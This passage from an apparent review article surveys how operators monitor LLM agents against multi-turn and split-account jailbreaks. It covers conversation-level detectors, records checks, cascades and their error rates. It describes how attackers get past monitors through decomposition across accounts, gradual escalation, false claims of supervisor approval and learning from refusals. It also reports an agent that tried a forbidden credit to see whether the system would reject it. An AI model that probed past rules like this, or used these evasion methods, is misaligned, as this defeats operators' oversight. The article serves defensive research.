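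A service has to connect the parts of a split goal to catch it. Liao and colleagues propose searching other sessions for related requests before judging the current one. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording, which would not connect a question about batteries with one about sensors. The researchers therefore trained a small model to find requests that serve the same hidden goal, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose models.

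A service can also group requests by account, but an attacker can open several accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what any monitor can then achieve. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They might all belong to one person who combines the answers elsewhere, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, the service receives the same information, so any monitor must treat the attacker and the strangers alike.

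One study tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help that the attacker needed. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None reliably stopped the attacks within these limits. The attacker succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time on types of task that the defences had not encountered. In another test, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that learned from which requests the service blocked succeeded 99.4%.

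These results apply when the service can't connect the accounts. If it can reliably group all the requests for one task, a monitor can stop the attack before the last part. Sun and colleagues suggest stronger identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Each leaves honest users with less money, privacy or convenience.

The shop can catch split requests more easily because each refund is tied to an order, whereas nothing similar links three innocent questions about chemistry. If a customer asks for three refunds of less than $150 on one order in three chats, perhaps from different accounts, all three calls include the same order number. A checker that adds up the earlier refunds on that order can stop the third without reading any of the conversations.

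Adding more checkers doesn't remove the problem entirely, because attackers can target the checkers too. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts eventually broke a layered system.

### Checkers that read the whole conversation

When an attack stays within one conversation, an operator can try to detect it by reading the full history. The simplest way is to give the transcript to a general safety model. Other methods keep a running summary or score of the conversation. Recent tests suggest that reading more of the history often doesn't help and can make detection worse.

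In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared four general models as detectors, once with the full conversation and once with only the last five turns. They used 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. None of the models did better with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.58 and 0.65, respectively. The researchers think the harmless early messages diluted the signs of an attack.

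DeepContext, their own detector, doesn't reread the transcript. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, e_t, and a recurrent neural network combines it with a summary of the conversation so far:

h_t = RNN(h_{t−1}, e_t)

Here h_t is the new summary, which the network carries forward to the next turn. A classifier then estimates the risk from both h_t and e_t, so it can react to a gradual change or to a single alarming message. Each update takes about 19 milliseconds.

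DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the next best detectors. It caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its flags were correct. One in five test conversations was an attack, so these figures imply about 28 false alarms in 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. If the shop had 20 attacks among its 10,000 daily conversations, the same error rates would produce about 17 correct flags and 350 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

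DeepContext's lead over the other detectors may not come mainly from its memory, because it also did best on single-message jailbreaks, where there is no history to remember. Its F1 score on those was 0.98, against 0.88 for the runner-up. Some test conversations came from the same collections as its training data, although the individual conversations were different. The researchers work for Highflame, which is developing the system. They also report a few false alarms on complex tool calls, which would matter for an agent with a refund tool.

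Conf-Guard addresses a different question, which is how to set the threshold for stopping a conversation. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, start with any score that falls as a conversation becomes more suspicious, and the system stops the conversation when the score reaches a threshold. To set it, they take n known attacks and choose the least strict threshold that satisfies

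number of attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) · γ

where γ is the share of attacks that the operator wants to stop. With 60 known attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop at least 55 of them, because 61 × 0.9 is 54.9. A result from statistics called conformal prediction then guarantees that the system will stop a new attack in time with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however good or bad the score is, but only if the new attack comes from the same mix as the known ones. When the researchers calibrated the system on some attack strategies and tested it on others, it missed the target in some cases.

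The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system stops honest users, since a system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. The researchers therefore measured how many attacks still got through when the system wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. They also tested Llama Guard 3 at the same false alarm rate, once with only the latest exchange and once with the earlier conversation too. In half the tests, they instructed the target model to comply more readily.

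| Attacks | Target model | Conf-Guard | Llama Guard 3, latest exchange | Llama Guard 3, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Ordinary | 19.8% | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| Written by people | More compliant | 47.2% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Automated, Gemini models | Ordinary | 10.1% | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| Automated, Gemini models | More compliant | 12.5% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Automated, GPT models | Ordinary | 3.8% | 22.1% | 42.8% |
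| Automated, GPT models | More compliant | 3.4% | 28.4% | 59.1% |

The two Llama Guard columns come close to the missing experiment of giving one checker the same jailbroken outputs with and without the conversation. But in both columns, Llama Guard also received the message that prompted the output. Adding the conversation history made little difference for attacks written by people, but it made Llama Guard miss far more of the automated attacks. The model tested was the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, and a larger model might do better. The results also can't show whether the additional misses came from the attackers' framing or just from the extra text.

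Conf-Guard did better, but nearly half of the human-written attacks on the more compliant model still got through. At the shop, wrongly stopping 5% of harmless conversations would affect about 500 customers a day. Conf-Guard follows the whole conversation, but much of its score comes from judging one turn at a time. It combines an existing jailbreak classifier, which usually reads only the current turn, with a measure of how unusual that turn is compared with harmless ones.

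A third approach looks inside the model that the attacker is talking to. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe, a detector originally designed for single prompts. It adds an agreeing reply, "Sure", to the user's text and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a text x by

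S(x) = cos(gradient for x, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a conversation, the researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score.

The results depended greatly on what the researchers counted as a normal conversation. They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, and scored messages in groups of three with Llama 3.1 8B. The detector had an AUROC of 0.98, close to perfect, when the normal conversations were harmless ones written by a model, but only 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations. The threshold that worked best on the model-written conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones, so testing only on model-written conversations would have led an operator to block most real ones.

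More history didn't help on this model. Against the real conversations, the AUROC was 0.81 for single messages and 0.74 for all the messages together. On Qwen2.5 7B, all the messages together did better than single messages, but every setting did poorly, with a best AUROC of 0.59. An operator who changes the model would therefore have to choose the amount of history again.

The detector did worst on 149 successful Crescendo attacks. When it scored single messages, its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. When it scored groups of three, its AUROC was 0.31, so it usually rated the attackers' messages as safer than those of ordinary users. The harmful text in a Crescendo attack is mainly in the agent's replies, which this detector never reads but a fresh-context check does.

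## Choosing what each checker sees and combining their verdicts

An operator can show a checker more than the output without showing it the whole conversation. Each addition lets the checker catch something new, but it may also give the customer or the agent another way to influence the verdict.

| What the checker reads | What it can catch | Route of influence it opens |
|---|---|---|
| The output only | Text that is harmful in any context, such as instructions for a weapon | The wording of the output |
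| The output and the rules | Replies that plainly break an operator's rule, such as a promise to waive the 30-day limit | The wording of the output |
| The output, the rules and trusted records | Actions that break a rule given the facts, such as a refund on day 74 | The wording of the output, and any record that the agent or customer can change |
| The latest exchange | Short answers such as "yes, that's right", and code words defined in the last message | The customer's last message |
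| The user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's prose | Actions that nobody asked for, and requests built up over several turns | Everything the customer has written |
| The whole history | Attacks spread over many turns, and missing steps such as a confirmation | Everything the customer and the agent have written |

### Records instead of the customer's story

The coffee-machine shop's 30-day rule depends on the delivery date and today's date. Nothing the customer says about the noise, the fault or what a fair shop would do changes either date. The shop's software can take the order number from the refund call, look up the delivery date itself and compare the dates without using a language model. It should also confirm that the order belongs to this customer, who could otherwise give the number of someone else's newer order.

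The check has to use the record that the rule depends on. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants a refund paid to a Mastercard. A check of the customer's profile would allow this, because the card is listed there as a valid payment method. But the order's payment history shows that the customer paid with a gift card, and the shop's rule ties the refund to that history. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) makes a similar comparison in software, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule about refund destinations that was in its system prompt.

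In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a records check with a transcript check. They simulated a retailer with six agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks covered 17 scenarios, such as a refund without a return. The simulated customers didn't know the retailer's policy and changed tactics when the agent refused. The records check was hand-written code that compared each proposed change with the retailer's database and the results of earlier tool calls. The transcript check was a language model that also read the policy and the whole conversation.

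| Average over six agents | No checker | Records check | Transcript check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack conversations that ended in failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Attack conversations with a forbidden action or unauthorized change | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Honest requests completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Honest conversations where the checker never approved a permitted action | | 0% | 8.1% |

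The transcript check stopped slightly more forbidden actions, but it also stopped many honest customers. In one case, staff had already approved a refund and the approval was on the customer's profile, but the transcript check blocked the refund three times for lack of further proof that the review had taken place. The records check scored perfectly with honest customers partly because the researchers wrote its rules from the same policy as the tasks and confirmed before the experiment that it allowed all the correct actions.

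In more than half of the failures when there was no checker, the agent took no forbidden action but failed to complete something the policy allowed, which Hashemi Rad and colleagues also count as a failure. A checker that only blocks actions can't do much about these failures.

One of their transcripts shows why the operator needs some check outside the agent. A customer wanted a $129.99 refund as store credit, sent to a new email address, and the agent correctly replied that this needed an approval on the account. The customer then claimed a supervisor had approved it. The agent looked again, found no approval, and reasoned that it should try to issue the credit and see whether the system rejected it.

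### When the rule is about the conversation

The records check had two known blind spots. In the first, a customer says she has lost access to her email and then asks for a password reset link. The request matches the records because the address is on file, and only the conversation shows that the agent should use a different procedure. In the second, a customer asks for a refund without returning the item. This request matched the records because the test reused an account on which staff had already approved that refund. A real attacker would rarely have such an account, so the second blind spot may matter less in practice.

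Some company rules are mainly about what the customer and agent say to each other. An airline may require the agent to offer insurance, summarize a booking and get a clear "yes" before making it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that 29 of the 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy depended on the dialogue or on earlier tool calls. They tested a language-model checker on this policy with and without access to the dialogue. In the 104 runs that required changing a booking, the agent completed none when the checker couldn't read the dialogue and 26% when it could. In runs where the agent should have refused, its success rate was similar, at 99.0% without the dialogue and 95.8% with it.

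Kang and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy a checker loses by not seeing the history. Let A be the proposed action, H the history, and p(H, A) the probability that the action complies with the policy given both. If the checker's error is the average squared difference between its predicted probability and the truth, the smallest possible extra error from reading only A is

E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

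This extra error is the average variance in the probability of compliance, p, among histories that lead to the same action. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a clear "yes". Then p is 1 for those histories and 0 for the rest, so the extra error is 0.25, the same as from guessing. For the shop's refund, once the checker reads the delivery date, p is the same whatever the customer said, so the extra error is zero.

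An operator can therefore reduce the checker's need for the transcript by turning parts of the conversation into records. If the airline's customers confirmed a booking by pressing a button, the software could store the confirmation and the checker could look it up. The customer could not create that record by persuading the agent.

A checker that has to read the dialogue can treat the customer's statements as claims to verify. *PolicyGuard* instructs its checker to trust only values that a tool has confirmed. The researchers ran the system four times on each of 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. When nobody attacked it, the system refused correctly in all four runs on every task. When the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, it did so on 87.5% of tasks. Without the checker, the agent did so on 75% of tasks in both cases. The instruction may have helped, but it didn't stop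 every false claim from working.

### Leaving out the agent's own words

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, uses a checker that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's prose might lead the checker to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Leaving out tool results also keeps the checker from reading hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

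Anthropic also found that adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The user's messages are useful to Claude Code's checker because the user is normally the person it protects. At the shop, the customer may be the attacker, so a request for a refund is not evidence that the refund is allowed. If the shop copied this design without changing what the checker treats as permission, the checker would still be exposed to the customer's arguments, though not the agent's. Even with friendly users, most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the checker recognized the danger but accepted a vague request or an earlier approval as consent.

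Trusted records also helped this checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and explicit rules for handling data. The share of attacks it missed, including attacks Anthropic had not seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

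### Removing the customer's words from the agent's context

The same idea can protect the agent itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls one version the context-minimization pattern. In its example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The agent first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message from the agent's context. The agent writes the quote from the query and its results, so the text about the discount can't affect the wording.

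The customer can still influence the query, so the software has to limit what a query can do. At the shop, the agent could turn each message into one of a few fixed requests, such as "refund order" with an order number, and then answer from the order record alone. A customer who argued about fairness for sixty messages would then trigger the same request as one who asked once.

The pattern works less well when the agent needs the customer's own words. A customer who describes a strange noise wants an answer about that noise, and a follow-up question such as "what about the other one?" makes no sense without the earlier messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with case studies but don't measure how many attacks it stops or how much it reduces answer quality.

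### Comparing the verdict with and without context

An April 2026 proposal called "cold evals" uses the difference between two safety scores as a warning sign that a user is steering the agent. At every turn, a separate model scores the agent's reply without any context, against a fixed description of the threats. The method tracks this cold score across turns and compares it with the safety score the main system gives the reply in context.

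A rising cold score suggests that the replies are becoming more dangerous, while a growing gap between the two scores suggests that the replies seem acceptable only because of the conversation around them. The two scores don't have to measure exactly the same thing, because the signal is the change in the gap.

Here is an invented series of scores for the coffee-machine shop, where 0 means no concern and 10 means a clear violation. The cold scorer has the shop's rules and the delivery date.

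| Turn | What the agent writes or does | Cold score | Score in context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines the refund because of the 30-day limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Lists common faults of this machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Says the noise could come from the pump | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Says the fault was probably there at delivery | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Apologizes for selling a faulty machine | 3 | 1 | 2 |
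| 6 | Agrees that the limit seems harsh in this case | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Says that a fair shop would make an exception | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | Says it would support an exception | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | Promises to refund the $400 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | Calls the refund tool | 9 | 2 | 7 |

If the system raised an alarm whenever the gap had grown by 3 points in five turns, it would raise one at turn 7, before the agent promised anything. If a novelist asked for a ransom note in the first message and kept working on it, the gap might stay at 5 throughout, and this rule would not flag the conversation. But it could flag a novel whose plot gradually became more violent.

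The proposal predicts many false positives of this kind in legitimately complex conversations. It therefore describes the method as a low-compute detector for flagging when a closer look is needed, and warns against using it in place of a full safety assessment. An alarm might trigger a review by a judge that reads the whole conversation, or a message asking the agent to consider whether someone is steering it. A small model could produce the cold score, because comparing a short text with a list of threats is a narrow task. To avoid delaying replies, the system could score each one a turn late or in small pieces while the agent writes it.

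An attacker could try to make the agent answer in small fragments that each look harmless. The author argues that this is hard to keep up over a long conversation because models tend to explain what they are doing. However, the session-splitting attacks found by Li and colleagues already work with such fragments.

The author has not built or tested any of this, and the existing evidence is mixed. The self-attribution tests by Khullar and colleagues found large gaps of this kind, but those gaps came from the model's leniency toward its own work, not from a user steering it. A system would first need a baseline for how large the gap usually is in honest conversations. The sign of the gap also matters. When a user and an agent share a code word, the cold score is too low and the score in context may be higher, so a system that looked only for high cold scores would miss this case.

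### Adding up risk over several turns

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built and tested a system that combines several judgements over a conversation. One module rates the current message for risk from 1 to 5. A second reads the whole history and decides whether it shows an attack. A third judges whether the agent's reply might help someone cause harm. The system then calculates a score for turn i:

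F_i = R_i + (1 − (R_i − 1)/4) · √(α·h² + β·r²)

R_i is the rating of the current message. h and r are the verdicts on the history and the reply from the previous turn. Each is either 0 or a fixed penalty γ, and α and β are their weights. The factor in front of the square root makes the earlier verdicts count most when the current message looks harmless. If the score has not fallen over three turns in a row, the system adds a further penalty. The system replies normally if the score is at most 2, replies more carefully if it is above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses if it is higher.

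As an invented example, suppose γ is 2 and both weights are 1. A message rated 2 gets a normal reply if nothing came before it. If the system flagged only the history or only the reply at the previous turn, the score is 2 + 0.75 · 2 = 3.5, so the agent answers more carefully. If it flagged both, the score is about 4.1 and the agent refuses.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, against X-Teaming and a tree-search attack called Tempest. The attacks succeeded on 73% to 100% of goals without a defence and on 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. On Llama 3, X-Teaming's success rate was 1.6% with the full system, 26.1% without the module that reads the history and 17.1% without the one that judges replies. Judging replies therefore helped considerably, even though the judgement takes effect only at the next turn.

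These results are much better than those of most of the whole-conversation detectors, but neither attack was designed to get past THRD. Most attacks triggered a refusal by the second message and nearly all by the third, and a more patient attacker might do better. Shuffling the history before the system read it raised Tempest's success rate only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. The system seems to rely more on what the messages contain than on the order in which they escalate.

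THRD increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. THRD also refuses everything after its first refusal in a conversation. This test used single messages, so it didn't measure how that rule affects honest users. If a system with this rule wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently at each turn, it would lock 18% of honest users out of their conversations within 20 turns.

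### Two stages and the arithmetic of rare attacks

A cascade runs a low-compute check on all traffic and a higher-compute one only on what the first check flags. The first can be fairly sensitive, because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to use less compute than their single exchange classifier.

In the first cascade, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which reads the activations the agent already computes while writing its reply. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

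| System | Computing cost relative to the old pair | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting in December 2025. It ran in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it is not a false positive rate.

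A second stage matters a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The first check catches 80% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The second catches 90% and also wrongly flags 1%.

| The service blocks an exchange when | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
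|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Both checks flag it | 72 | about 100 | 42% |
| Either check flags it | 98 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |

If the two checks make their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree removes 99% of the false alarms and loses only 8 of the 80 hits. Independence means that a flag from the first check doesn't change how likely the second is to flag a harmless exchange, or a harmful one. But two similar models may well flag the same odd-looking text. If the second check flagged 30% of the first check's false alarms, about 3,000 would remain, and only about 2% of the remaining flags would be correct.

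Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. They measured this correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it provides little evidence about whether the two share false alarms. The classifier reads the exchange, and the probe reads activations that the agent computed with the conversation in its context, so neither is a fresh-context check. In earlier experiments with Crescendo, a longer history could make harmful text look more harmless in a model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues note that an output-only classifier could be added as a further layer, but they chose the simpler system.

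Claude Code's checker also works in two stages, which use the same model and input. The first is instructed to block when in doubt, and the second reasons carefully about whatever the first flags. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it released some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

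In a cascade like this, an attacker only has to fool one of the two stages. If a fresh-context check flags the shop's refund and a second checker then reads the conversation to decide whether the flag was a mistake, the customer's story may fool the second checker. For a firm rule such as the 30-day limit, the records check should be able to block the refund by itself. It would raise few false alarms, because it only compares dates. Claude Code now treats some actions this way. For example, its checker is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks.

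People who review flagged cases may not check them carefully. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated checker stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The shop's staff would have more time and know the rules, but they might also start approving refunds by habit if most flags were false alarms.

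### Delay, streaming and what a refusal reveals

A records check adds almost no delay because it runs as ordinary code. The transcript check that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested added about one model call per conversation, because it ran only when the agent tried to change something. THRD runs at every turn and took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama on a single graphics card, mostly to reread the history.

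A checker that scores a reply while the model writes it can stop the reply partway, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't end a harmless reply. A design that gives its verdict a turn late, such as the cold score or THRD's judgement of replies, can still interrupt a gradual attack before it reaches its goal. It can't stop the refund, because the money has gone by the next turn, so the software has to hold an action until the check has finished.

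Attackers can also learn from each refusal. Ma and colleagues found that X-Teaming's success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2% when THRD no longer kept refusing after its first refusal, which let the attacker recover from some refusals. An attacker can still get around persistent refusal by opening a new conversation, unless the service also tracks the account or the order. The cold-evals proposal suggests letting the warning signal build up silently, which would make it harder for the attacker to tell whether an attempt failed because of its wording or the ten turns before it.

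Secrecy hurts honest users, who need to know what to do next. In the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, the checkers' feedback to the agent identified the unmet requirement and suggested a permitted step. After a block by the records check, 92% of conversations still ended correctly, compared with 65% after a block by the transcript check. How much to explain can depend on the kind of check. The shop can safely tell a customer that the refund period ended 44 days ago, because no rewording will change the delivery date. If a language model blocked a reply because of its content, a detailed explanation would help an attacker choose the next wording, so a standard refusal is safer.
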